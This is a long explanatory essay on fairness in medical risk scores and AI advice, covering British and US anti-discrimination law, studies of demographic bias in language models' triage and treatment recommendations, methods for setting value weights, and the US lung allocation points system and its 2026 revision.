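Britain's Equality Act 2010 explicitly treats age and race differently. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. A hospital can justify direct discrimination based on age by showing that the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", but it generally can't justify direct discrimination based on race, even if its intentions are good.

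If a 35-year-old challenged the UK liver score, for example, NHS Blood and Transplant could say that it aimed to save lives and gain more years of life from scarce livers. The patient could reply that a score that ignores everything after five years is a poor way to gain more years of life. A court could then weigh the harm to younger patients against the benefit of the scheme. The American test leaves less room for this weighing because it focuses on whether age is a necessary stand-in for something else.

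The Act's ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so the children who waited up to five times as long as adults for a heart could not have used it to challenge the old rules.

Disability has its own rules. A hospital can't justify treating someone worse because they are disabled, but it can justify a decision based on a consequence of the disability, such as weak breathing muscles, if the decision is proportionate. It must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and people who aren't disabled can't complain that disabled people receive better treatment.

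In Britain, a rule that applies to everyone but puts one racial group at a disadvantage is still unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A British hospital might therefore have had to justify using the cost model.

### How good are the reasons for the differences?

One reason to be more lenient about age is that almost everyone who is young now will later be old. In 1976 the US Supreme Court gave a similar reason for not protecting older people as strictly as racial minorities. But as the discussion of Daniels showed, this reasoning holds only if the rules stay stable for most of a lifetime. It also doesn't justify leniency about a disability someone has from birth.

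History helps explain why the law treats race more strictly than age or disability. Governments and hospitals have so often used race to exclude people that suspicion is reasonable even when a particular use looks harmless. But history can't explain the whole difference, because disabled people have also suffered segregation and forced sterilisation, and the law still lets doctors consider disability.

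The law also treats disability differently because disability often changes what a patient needs from a doctor. If doctors were banned from noticing disability, deaf patients would go without interpreters and some patients would get the wrong coma score. Race seldom requires a different service, so laws on race can protect everyone by the same rule. This is why both Welch and the petitioners could rely on Title VI.

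Age is also harder to replace as a predictor than race. Race made little difference to decisions about statins, and cystatin C can largely replace it in estimates of kidney function. This is a strong practical reason to treat the two attributes differently, but it depends on the tool. Nobody has yet found a similar substitute for race in the colorectal cancer model, where it helps to correct for poorly recorded family history. A law that considered how easily each tool could do without an attribute might permit race in the cancer model and forbid it in the kidney equation. But hospitals would find such a law harder to follow, and it would give them more opportunities to defend a racial adjustment that later turned out to be wrong.

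## Do language models recognise clinically relevant differences?

A hospital can look up whether its kidney equation uses race, but it can't look up whether a general language model such as GPT or Gemini does. A risk score has a stated target variable and treatment threshold, while a language model that gives medical advice usually has neither. Its developer trains it to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjusts it using people's ratings of its answers. If it recommends a blood thinner, nobody can look up what level of risk it treated as high enough to treat or how much weight it gave to age.

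Language models also receive demographic details differently from risk scores. A score uses only the inputs on its form, but a language model can read a doctor's note, which might describe a retired bus driver who uses a wheelchair or include a first name that suggests both sex and race. Deleting these details isn't a reliable solution. *Calibrated?* (2026) notes that social details often matter to a patient's care, and that models can infer a deleted attribute from clues such as family history. Fairness penalties like those in the earlier risk-model experiments are also hard to apply to free text. So researchers mostly test language models by changing the input and comparing the answers.

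### Changing one detail in a vignette

The usual test starts with a vignette, a short description of a patient. Researchers make copies that differ only in a demographic label and ask the model the same question about each. *FairMedQA* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the answer should stay the same when the sensitive attribute changes.

For some patients, it is correct to make the same recommendation regardless of age. If a rabid dog bites a man, he needs the vaccine at once, whether he is 50 or 75. A model that recommended it only to the 50-year-old would make a dangerous mistake.

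Now suppose the man has atrial fibrillation and no other illness. Under the stroke score, his age alone qualifies him for a blood thinner at 75 but not at 50. A model that gives the same advice at both ages passes the test but is wrong at one of them. Sex can matter in the same way, as it does in diagnosing anaemia. A model that ignored age, sex and race would get a perfect score on this test.

### Two large tests in emergency medicine

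Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income ones. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that they were more likely to send Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health evaluations about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

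Some of these labels could affect what good care is. A homeless patient may need a hospital bed for an illness that someone else could recover from at home. But a high income is not a medical reason for a scan, and it is hard to think of a clinical reason for a sixfold difference in mental health evaluations between patients with identical symptoms. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers compared the answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's own answer when the case had no label. Most swap tests lack such a check. The differences did not match what doctors would recommend. Prompting reduced the bias in 67 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models tested.

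Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether a patient's sex changes the urgency rating a model gives. They built 9,346 pairs of vignettes from the records of a Boston emergency department. The two patients in each pair had different first names and sexes but the same age, symptoms, vital signs and medicines. Five models rated each patient on the hospital's scale, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers left 22 vignettes unpaired because swapping the patient's sex would make no sense for conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease.

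| Model | Pairs with different ratings | The same, with name, age and sex hidden | Times the woman was rated less urgent, for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The first column of percentages exaggerates the effect of sex. Once the researchers hid the name, age and sex, the two vignettes in a pair were practically identical, so most of the remaining disagreement was probably random. Nemotron seems to have been so inconsistent that its 43.8 per cent is a poor measure of bias. Young and Matthews measured this randomness directly only for Gemini, which gave different ratings to the same vignette in 2 of 499 repeats.

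When DeepSeek rated the man and woman in a pair differently, it more often rated the woman less urgent, an imbalance that random variation can't explain. In every 1,000 pairs, it rated the woman less urgent about 82 times and the man about 38 times. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent 91 times and the man only 10.

Men and women with chest pain both need prompt tests, even though heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age. Young and Matthews cite evidence that hospitals already take longer to assess women with heart attacks and similar emergencies. Gemini's results by age also fit poorly with a defence based on men's higher risk. Men's and women's risks of heart disease become more alike in old age, but Gemini's imbalance across all complaints rose from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those aged 65 or over.

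DeepSeek would have passed a calibration check. At each urgency level it assigned, the share of patients the hospital later admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between women and men. A few dozen lopsided ratings in every 1,000 hardly change those shares.

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, but it raised the share of pairs with different ratings from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent for GPT-4.1-Nano and from 12.7 to 34.3 per cent for Mistral. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all five models' agreement with the nurses' original ratings. With that prompt, Gemini put 93 per cent of patients in the most urgent category.

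Even without these instructions, the models often disagreed with the nurses. Gemini, the most accurate of the five, matched their ratings in only 44 per cent of cases, and it rated 78 per cent of the patients most in need of resuscitation one level too low. Some disagreement is to be expected, because only the nurses could see the patients. But a model that treated men and women identically could still underrate the urgency of the sickest patients of both sexes.

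Models built for medicine can also be unstable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added short demographic descriptions to medical questions without changing the clinical facts, and 20.3 per cent of 5,400 answers changed. Several versions of OpenBioLLM, a medical model, changed more than 60 per cent of their answers. Google's MedGemma changed the fewest on average, but of the 68 changes that could be classified by direction, 47 were towards more aggressive care.

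All these figures date quickly. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, reports tests of GPT-4o from July 2024. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 with newer generations, which may behave differently. A hospital would need to test the version it plans to use, and test again after each update.

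### Tests of age and disability

Age is a harder test because a model may be right to change its answer when the patient's age changes. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) gave six models spoken descriptions of patients, using voices of different ages. Four of the models recommended surgery at significantly different rates for younger and older patients. One recommended it for 73.5 per cent of elderly patients, 11.8 percentage points below its rate for the comparison group. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average gap fell from 4.9 to 3.7 percentage points, but the number of models with a significant difference rose from four to five.

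*MedVoiceBias* treats the 11.8-point gap as a sign that older patients could miss treatment they need. That may be true, but many operations are riskier in old age, so a careful surgeon would also recommend some of them less often. To tell caution from prejudice, researchers would need surgeons' judgements of which patients should have the operation at each age. A model that guesses age from a voice may also guess wrong, because a hoarse 50-year-old might sound 75.

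Young and Matthews also found that all five models agreed less with the nurses when they removed name, age and sex together. They caution that part of this drop may come from removing age, which is relevant to triage. When they hid name and sex but kept age, Gemini showed no clear tilt against women (a ratio of 0.95), while DeepSeek still showed a tilt, though a smaller one (1.25). So hiding name and sex may protect women with one model but not fully with another.

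Swapping labels works even less well for disability, because the label often adds a medical fact. Suppose a vignette describes a patient with a low coma score, and a second version adds that she has cerebral palsy and has never been able to speak. The model should now interpret her score differently, but it should not assume that her life is less worth saving. A test that measures only whether the answer changed can't show whether the model reinterpreted the score or valued her life less.

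*HealMed* (2026), which tests medical answers in several languages, uses a broader standard. Its evaluators mark an answer down if it stereotypes a group or if its advice is clearly unsafe or unsuitable for relevant patients because of their age, sex, pregnancy, disability or other characteristics. This catches models that ignore a real difference as well as those that invent one. But both failures count under the same heading, so a developer would have to read the evaluators' explanations to know whether a model gave disability too little weight or too much.

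### Knowing when a difference matters

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure separately whether language models overlook differences between groups that matter and whether they treat groups differently when they shouldn't, though not in medicine. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by never distinguishing between groups. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same.

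Wang and colleagues also separated questions of fact from questions of value. Labour statistics can answer a factual question, such as which racial group is overrepresented in an occupation. A value-based question is, for example, whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. The "right" answer depends on a moral view, in this case that employers should correct for past discrimination. Wang and colleagues state these views so that users who disagree can leave those questions out.

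Distinguishing questions of fact from questions of value is useful in medicine. Whether a 75-year-old with atrial fibrillation has a higher stroke risk than a 50-year-old with the same condition is a question of fact, but deciding whether a 35-year-old should get a liver before a 65-year-old also requires a value judgement. A model that presents its answer to the second question as purely factual hides that judgement.

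The researchers used two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, N the number on which it should, and F the number on which it picks out a group when it should treat both the same. Then

difference awareness = A / N and contextual awareness = A / (A + F).

For example, a model might correctly pick out a group in 700 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly pick one out in 300 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness and contextual awareness would both be 70 per cent. If a prompt made it more reluctant to distinguish between groups, those numbers might fall to 400 and 100. Its contextual awareness would then rise to 80 per cent, but its difference awareness would fall to 40 per cent.

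In late 2024 Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Their developers have since replaced all ten. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on either of the new scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so gains in general ability may not improve difference awareness.

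The researchers then gave three of the larger models four prompts that other teams had designed to reduce bias, including an instruction to answer as if the model had never seen any protected characteristics. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and most on the value-based questions. Some correct factual answers also became wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

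Training had a better effect than these prompts. For five models, the researchers compared the version trained only on raw text with the version its developer had then trained to follow instructions. The later training improved both scores. It combined instruction-following with efforts to make the models less harmful, so the comparison can't show which helped.

Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness, especially on value-based questions, but also led the models to make more unjustified distinctions. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found a related problem in medicine. Across 47 models, 0.7 per cent of answers introduced a demographic detail missing from the question, and prompts about equity raised this share to 33.1 per cent. Most of these additions were harmless general remarks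 about a population, but in 2.4 per cent of all responses to the equity prompts, the addition changed the answer, almost always to a wrong one.

A single instruction to be fair therefore seems unlikely to work for both the rabies patient and the atrial fibrillation patient. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tests an approach that separates judging whether the situation calls for a distinction from making the decision itself. This suits medicine because a doctor could check the model's reason for using a patient's age before accepting its advice.

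### The same boy, advised for different people

A model can recognise every relevant fact and still give different advice depending on whose interests it serves. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90 per cent of boys his age. His growth hormone reached 8 units in a test. Doctors in the United States consider more than 10 normal, but many other countries set the threshold at 7, so whether he has a deficiency depends on where he lives. Two years of daily injections might add a couple of centimetres to his height or nothing, with a small risk of side effects.

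Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 this case and told it to answer as the boy's doctor, insurer or parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, one of the researchers, presented a similar case the following year. GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to act as a hormone specialist, but gave a scientific-sounding argument against it when told to represent an insurer.

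Decision analysis, which doctors have used since the 1950s, explains how both answers can be reasonable. It separates the probability of each outcome from how much someone values it. Suppose the injections have a 40 per cent chance of working. Treatment is then worthwhile if the extra height is worth more than 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4) the burden of treatment. A boy who hates being short might think it is worth four times the burden, while an insurer that counts the price of the drug as part of the burden might think it is worth less than 2.5 times.

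The danger is that a language model can blend the evidence and the values into one persuasive paragraph. If the model also quoted a lower chance of success when answering as the insurer, it would be distorting the evidence as well as applying different values. A hospital could test for this by asking for the probability separately in each role and checking that it stays the same.

A model's advice reflects values even when nobody assigns it a role. Yu and colleagues point out that an early OpenAI model was trained partly on the preferences of about 40 hired contractors, so its default advice reflected their judgements and OpenAI's instructions to them. Commercial interests may also influence advice, as a study announced by Mount Sinai in November 2026 found that drug advertisements can affect which treatments models recommend.

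### What developers tell their models

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to treat similar cases similarly. It also told them to ignore protected traits such as race or religion in subjective evaluations, unless they were explicitly instructed to use those traits and the traits were legally relevant. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic listed equal and fair treatment among the values the model should weigh, and barred businesses from using Claude to discriminate illegally against their users.

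Neither passage discusses medical decisions. OpenAI's exception refers to legal relevance, but age belongs in a stroke estimate because it is medically relevant. A model could reasonably treat the estimate as a factual question outside the rule, though it is less clear how it should treat a judgement about who needs a hospital bed most. Anthropic's ban doesn't rule out using age in either case, since that is often lawful, but it doesn't specify when a model should. A hospital that wants consistent answers would have to write more specific instructions and test them on cases where a patient's age should change the advice and cases where it should not.

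## How should the trade-off be written into an AI system?

Before a hospital can write such instructions, it has to decide how to weigh one patient's benefit against another's. It can state the answer in three main ways. It can set a constraint on group rates, such as equal treatment rates for old and young. It can have the system maximize total benefit, using value weights that count some patients' benefits more heavily. Or it can set a clinical threshold, treat everyone above it and list the exceptions that doctors may make. All three trade benefits to one group against benefits to another, but only the second makes the relative weights explicit.

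### 250 places for 2,000 patients

An invented stroke prevention programme has 250 places, and treatment halves a patient's five-year risk of a stroke.

| Risk without treatment | Older patients | Younger patients | Strokes prevented per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 400 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 400 | 750 | 0.01 |

If the clinic treats the patients at highest risk first, all 250 places go to patients with a 30 per cent risk, and the programme prevents 37.5 strokes. Demographic parity gives 125 places to each age group. The older group's places all go to patients at 30 per cent, but only 50 younger patients have a risk that high, so the other 75 places go to younger patients at 10 per cent. With this allocation, the programme prevents 30 strokes.

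Under parity, the last older patient to get a place has a 30 per cent risk and the last younger one has a 10 per cent risk. Treating the older patient prevents three times as many strokes as treating the younger one. If the clinic thinks this allocation is right, it must value preventing one stroke in a younger patient as much as preventing three in older patients. The constraint therefore contains an implicit value weight of 3.

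But writing the number down doesn't reliably produce parity. The table shows the total value of three policies when a stroke in a younger patient counts as much as 2, 3 or 4 strokes in older patients.

| Policy | Places (older / younger) | Strokes prevented (older / younger) | Value at weight 2 | At weight 3 | At weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 200 / 50 | 30 / 7.5 | 45 | 52.5 | 60 |
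| Parity | 125 / 125 | 18.75 / 11.25 | 41.25 | 52.5 | 63.75 |
| All places to the young | 0 / 250 | 0 / 17.5 | 35 | 52.5 | 70 |

If w is the weight given to a younger patient's benefit relative to an older patient's, a place is worth 0.05w for a younger patient at 10 per cent risk and 0.15 for an older patient at 30 per cent. Every place therefore goes to the older group when w is below 3, which includes equal weights, and to the younger group when w is above 3. At exactly 3, all the policies tie, so no weight makes parity better than both alternatives.

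The switch is this sudden because the example has only three levels of risk. In a real clinic, raising the weight would move places gradually, and some weight would produce an equal split. But that weight would depend on the number of places. With 80 places in this example, parity would mean treating only patients at 30 per cent risk in both groups, which implies a weight of 1. With 600 places, the last older patient treated would have a 10 per cent risk and the last younger one 2 per cent, which implies a weight of 5. Parity is therefore an unreliable substitute for a value judgement, because a change in the budget would change how much a young patient's stroke counts even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

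A clinic might have a good reason to give younger patients more weight. If a stroke cost a younger patient 20 healthy years on average and an older patient 8, counting healthy years lost would give younger patients 2.5 times the weight. That still wouldn't move any places, because treating the highest-risk patients first is the best policy for every weight from one-third to 3. A committee split between weights of 1 and 2.5 could therefore agree on this policy without agreeing on the weight.

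### What each form makes visible

A fairness constraint makes the gap between groups visible, and anyone can check it by counting patients. However, it doesn't show that parity results in 7.5 more strokes, or which patients have them.

A weight specifies how much one goal counts relative to another, but committee members can't tell from it alone how places will be allocated. They might approve a weight of 3.1 as a modest preference for the young, then discover that no older patient gets a place. They need to see the resulting allocation before they vote.

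A threshold is the easiest of the three to explain to a patient. A doctor can say that the programme takes people whose risk is at least 30 per cent and that the patient's risk is 10 per cent. But the patient can't tell whether 30 per cent reflects the harms of treatment or a shortage of places. Each time a doctor makes an exception and gives a place to someone at 10 per cent instead of someone at 30, the programme prevents 0.1 fewer strokes, so 20 such exceptions would mean two more strokes. An exception that corrects a mistaken record doesn't have this effect, because the patient's true risk was high all along.

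A hospital can use explicit weights to choose between policies, give doctors the chosen policy as a threshold, and monitor group rates for signs of error without forcing them to be equal.

### Deriving a weight from harms and benefits

A treatment threshold already contains one kind of weight, as the net benefit calculation for statins showed. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a stroke, and H the harm of treating someone who would not. As Pfohl and colleagues show, the best threshold for a calibrated model is

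t = H / (H + B).

If one benefit is worth nine harms, the treatment threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. With unlimited places, treating everyone whose risk is at least 10 per cent would cover 850 people, 135 of whom would have had strokes. Each of the other 715 treatments subtracts one-ninth of a benefit, so the net benefit is 135 − 715/9, or about 56. Treating all 2,000 would give 158 − 1,842/9, or about −47, which is worse than treating nobody.

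This method suits plentiful treatments such as statins. The number comes from patients' views on side effects and from trials of how well the drug works. But net benefit gives every patient's stroke the same weight by default, so it can't be used to decide whether a younger or poorer patient's stroke should count for more, and by how much.

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, a method from health economics, addresses that question. Analysts estimate how much health each group gains from a programme, and how much each loses because the money can't be spent elsewhere. They then give more weight to gains for groups with worse lifetime health. In a common version, if two groups can expect H₁ and H₂ years of healthy life, a small gain to the first counts

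(H₂ / H₁)^ε

times as much as the same gain to the second. The number ε measures how strongly a society dislikes inequality in health. Suppose poor patients can expect 60 healthy years and rich patients 72. If ε is 0, gains to both groups count equally. If ε is 2, a gain to a poor patient counts 1.44 times as much, and if it is 6, about three times as much.

The formula gives the same weight to any two groups with the same gap in health, which makes it harder to favour one group arbitrarily. Somebody still has to choose ε and which groups to compare. Comparing income groups would favour the poor, while comparing people by the years they have lived would favour the young, as in the fair innings argument.

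### Paying for equality directly

Some people value equal treatment rates for their own sake. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets a decision-maker set how much weight to give this preference. The system maximises the value of the outcomes minus a penalty, λ, for each unit of difference in spending between groups.

Their main example is a programme of free rides to court. People who miss a court date can be arrested, and a ride might help them attend. The researchers used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If the county used an $80,000 budget to get as many people as possible to court, it would spend $7.40 per white client but only $5.38 per Vietnamese client. A county might accept some more missed court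 dates to narrow that gap.

In the stroke programme, treating the highest-risk patients first means treating 20 per cent of older patients and 5 per cent of younger ones, a gap of 15 points. Closing the gap would result in 7.5 more strokes, or half a stroke per point. The clinic should equalise the rates if it thinks each point is worth more than half a stroke, and keep treating by risk if it thinks each point is worth less. Giving younger patients' strokes a weight of 4 would instead keep moving places to younger patients after the rates were equal, until they had every place. The clinic therefore has to know whether it wants equal rates or wants to help younger patients.

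Stating the preference as a penalty also gives people a specific trade-off they can reject. Few patients would agree that narrowing the gap between age groups is worth half a stroke per percentage point, since older people's higher rate reflects their higher risk. Many more might accept some additional strokes to close a gap between neighbourhoods caused by where a hospital was built. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that US law forbids pursuing parity between protected groups in some settings, and a weight attached to race would be much harder to defend in court than one attached to age.

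### Asking people

The same researchers surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary county where Black residents lived further from the courthouse. Most respondents would let some more people go to jail to give more rides to Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party. These preferences about rides to court may not carry over to decisions about strokes.

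A common way to get weights from a survey is a discrete choice experiment, which *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs* proposed for organ allocation. Respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that differ in several ways, and researchers fit a function to their choices. The options might be patients who differ in age and in how many years they would gain from a kidney. If the fitted function gives 0.2 points for each year gained and 0.6 for being under 40, respondents give being under 40 the same weight as three years gained.

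The method for converting survey answers into weights can matter as much as the answers. *Priority setting in health* surveyed people in the Waikato region of New Zealand about five criteria for health spending. Weights based on respondents' average ratings gave equity 19 per cent among non-Māori respondents and 20 per cent among Māori. A formula based only on the order of the criteria gave equity 9 per cent because it ranked fourth. The formula gives fourth place that weight even when the criterion nearly tied for first, as equity did. The researchers chose the first method because it matched people's answers better.

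Another approach is to infer weights from decisions already made. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, did this with the ranked lists that US computers produced for donated lungs. In their type of model, the probability that candidate i comes first on a list is

exp(β · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · xⱼ),

where xᵢ describes the candidate, the sum covers everyone on the list, and β contains the weights. The same formula applies to second place among the remaining candidates, and so on. The researchers look for the weights that best explain the actual order. Proximity to the donor turned out to matter most.

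Inferring weights from a current policy can show people how much weight it gives each factor, but not how much it should give. The old lung allocation rules gave distance so much influence because they offered lungs first to patients within a fixed circle around the donor hospital. Copying the inferred weights into a new system would preserve that choice, just as a model trained on past treatment decisions can preserve past mistakes.

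### Weighted points for lungs

The US has used explicit weights to allocate lungs since March 2023. Under the previous rules, a candidate 248 nautical miles from the donor could come before a sicker one at 252, because lungs were offered first to candidates within 250. The new system, called continuous distribution, adds up points for each candidate. The table shows the weights from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, including a change made in May 2026.

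| What earns points | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (one year counted) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Long expected survival with one (five years counted) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make matching hard | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

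*Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) simulated six sets of weights before the system began, using candidates from 2018 and 2019. The old rules led to 435 simulated deaths on the waiting list over the two years, and the new rules led to far fewer.

| Weight for being close to the donor | Deaths if both kinds of survival count equally | Deaths if survival without a transplant counts double |
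|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

OPTN had to choose between prioritizing need and prioritizing survival after treatment. It chose weights that led to 260 deaths over two years in the simulation, 29 more than the 231 under the alternative, so that more lungs would go to people likely to live longest with them. The benefit is harder to see, because the simulation followed recipients for only two years and survival over that period was similar under all the weights. The score also counts survival only in the first five years after a transplant, a weakness it shares with the UK liver score.

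The simulations also showed which groups would lose under the new rules. Candidates aged 65 or over received 36 per cent of transplants under the old rules and 30 to 33 per cent under the new ones, although fewer of them died waiting. Transplant rates rose for Latino candidates but fell for Black and white candidates under most of the weights. OPTN could consider these effects before the new rules affected any patient.

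*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early studies of real patients, which found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since the change.

### The change of 2026

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that hospitals and organ agencies had departed from the official order for lungs more often since the points system began. The next month, the OPTN board voted to raise the weight for proximity from 10 to 15 per cent and shrink every other weight in proportion. The board hoped that shorter journeys would make the rules easier to follow.

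A small change in weights can reverse the order of two patients. Imagine that one candidate has 50 of the 90 points not based on distance, plus 3 of the 10 for proximity, and a second has 45 and 7.5. The first leads by 53 to 52.5. Under the new weights, if the distance scale stayed the same, the second would lead by 53.8 to 51.7, although neither patient's health or location had changed. (OPTN also replaced the distance scale, so the real effect would differ somewhat.)

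OPTN's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' organisation, argued that the problem of lungs being allocated out of order had largely resolved itself. It also cited modelling that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, especially among hard-to-match patients. RT Magazine reports that a study by Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that the new weights would lower the priority of nearly 24 per cent of the highest-priority candidates, and that people with blood type O would be among the worst affected.

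Valapour and colleagues simulated raising the weight for proximity from 10 to 15 per cent and found only nine more deaths over two years. But they took all five percentage points from the two survival measures, while OPTN also took some from the weight for patients who are hard to match, so the real number could be higher. HRSA's evidence for the change was also weak. It showed that departures from the official order rose after the points system began, but not that the system caused them.

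The board used an emergency procedure that let the change take effect in May 2026, before the public comment period ended on 3 July. By late November, OPTN had not announced a final vote.

### Kidneys and livers

OPTN had planned similar systems for kidneys and livers. For livers, OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to compare the factors two at a time, using the analytic hierarchy process. For example, if urgency and distance are the only factors and someone says urgency matters three times as much as distance, urgency gets 75 per cent of the weight and distance gets 25. By the summer of 2024, OPTN had draft scales for the liver factors and had decided to keep its existing measures of urgency (OPTN, 2024). The kidney committee had requested its first simulations, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*.

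HRSA then told OPTN to pause. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, said the main reason was that OPTN had limited money and more urgent problems. To resume, OPTN would have to submit a plan to reduce out-of-order allocation of lungs and another to monitor the next organ. No restart had been announced by late November 2026, so OPTN still allocates kidneys and livers under the older rules.

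Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that organ agencies skipped patients on the list for 19 per cent of transplants from dead donors in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier. Some of these departures may have saved an organ from going to waste. But when agencies skip patients this often, the choice between weights of 10 and 15 per cent in a specification may have less effect than the unwritten preferences of the staff who decide which patients are offered organs.

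### Who should set the weights?

Doctors and statisticians know best how long patients are likely to live, but that gives them no special authority on how much a year of life should count. The people who live with the result have a better claim to decide. The longest test of this idea is the US kidney allocation system that took effect in 2014, which Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes. Patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates spent ten years collaborating and compromising on it, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, a university research institute.

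Participation changed the result. After transplant centres objected, for example, the committee gave up ranking everyone by years of life gained. *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022) quotes an article in which Robinson concludes that a more democratic approach to AI "is messy, but it can work". This is one case, and it doesn't show that a smaller group would have chosen worse.

The ten years also delayed the benefits of the new rules. If those rules added 8,380 years of life annually, as OPTN had predicted, each year of delay lost about that many. Public involvement didn't cause all of the delay, but a hospital buying an AI system can't spend a decade involving the public.

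Public comments are quicker but attract people who already have a stake. By the last weeks of the lung consultation, nearly 350 people had sent comments through the Lung Transplant Foundation's online form, but people whom no doctor had referred for a transplant were unlikely to be among them. A random survey can reach those people, though they may have only a few minutes to think about their answers. A practical compromise is to use a survey to find the range of weights people would accept, then ask a panel that includes patients to choose within that range after seeing who gains and loses. For a national organ system, an accountable public body should make the final choice, because patients at different hospitals compete for the same organs. For a local programme, the hospital's board could make it. The developer shouldn't make the choice by leaving a default in the software.

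One objection is that explicit weights make it easier for powerful people to take control. In a 2023 comment to OPTN, the Hume-Lee Transplant Center wrote that the liver plan was "handing a handful of people the ability to twist dials" and move organs from patient to patient. The lung change seems to support this worry, since the board overrode its expert committee and changed everyone's score within six months.

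Every system has weights, and hiding them protects only the people who set them. Opponents of the lung change could see how many points each group of patients had lost, simulate the effect and organise against it. Few UK liver patients had that chance while the role of age in their score was obscure. But seeing a bad change isn't enough to stop it, as the lung patients found. Explicit weights also need rules for changing them, such as requiring published simulations and a comment period before a change takes effect. An emergency change could expire after six months unless the board voted to renew it.

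### What the specification should record

A hospital can put these decisions in a short document that doctors, patients and the next developer can read. Here is one for the stroke programme.

| Entry | What the clinic could write |
|---|---|
| Target and horizon | A stroke within five years if the patient goes untreated |
| Protected inputs | Age, because risks would be wrong for both age groups without it. Review this if scans can measure the state of the arteries directly |
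| Threshold | 30 per cent, because there are only 250 places. Treatment would be worthwhile from 10 per cent |
| Weights | A stroke counts the same at any age. Any weight from one-third to 3 for younger patients would give the same result |
| Known losers | 600 patients at 10 per cent risk, among whom treatment would have prevented about 30 strokes |
| Exceptions and appeals | A doctor can correct a wrong record. A patient can ask for a review by a named person, who must reply within two weeks |
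| Monitoring | Missed strokes by age, sex, race and disability every six months, with the number of patients in each group |
| Review | After one year, or sooner if the number of places changes by more than a fifth |

The entry for known losers may be the hardest to publish, because the clinic has to admit that some people will have strokes the programme could have prevented. But leaving the entry out would not protect those patients, and their number is a good argument for more places. The appeal route has to let someone change the outcome, which doctors could not do with the UK liver score.

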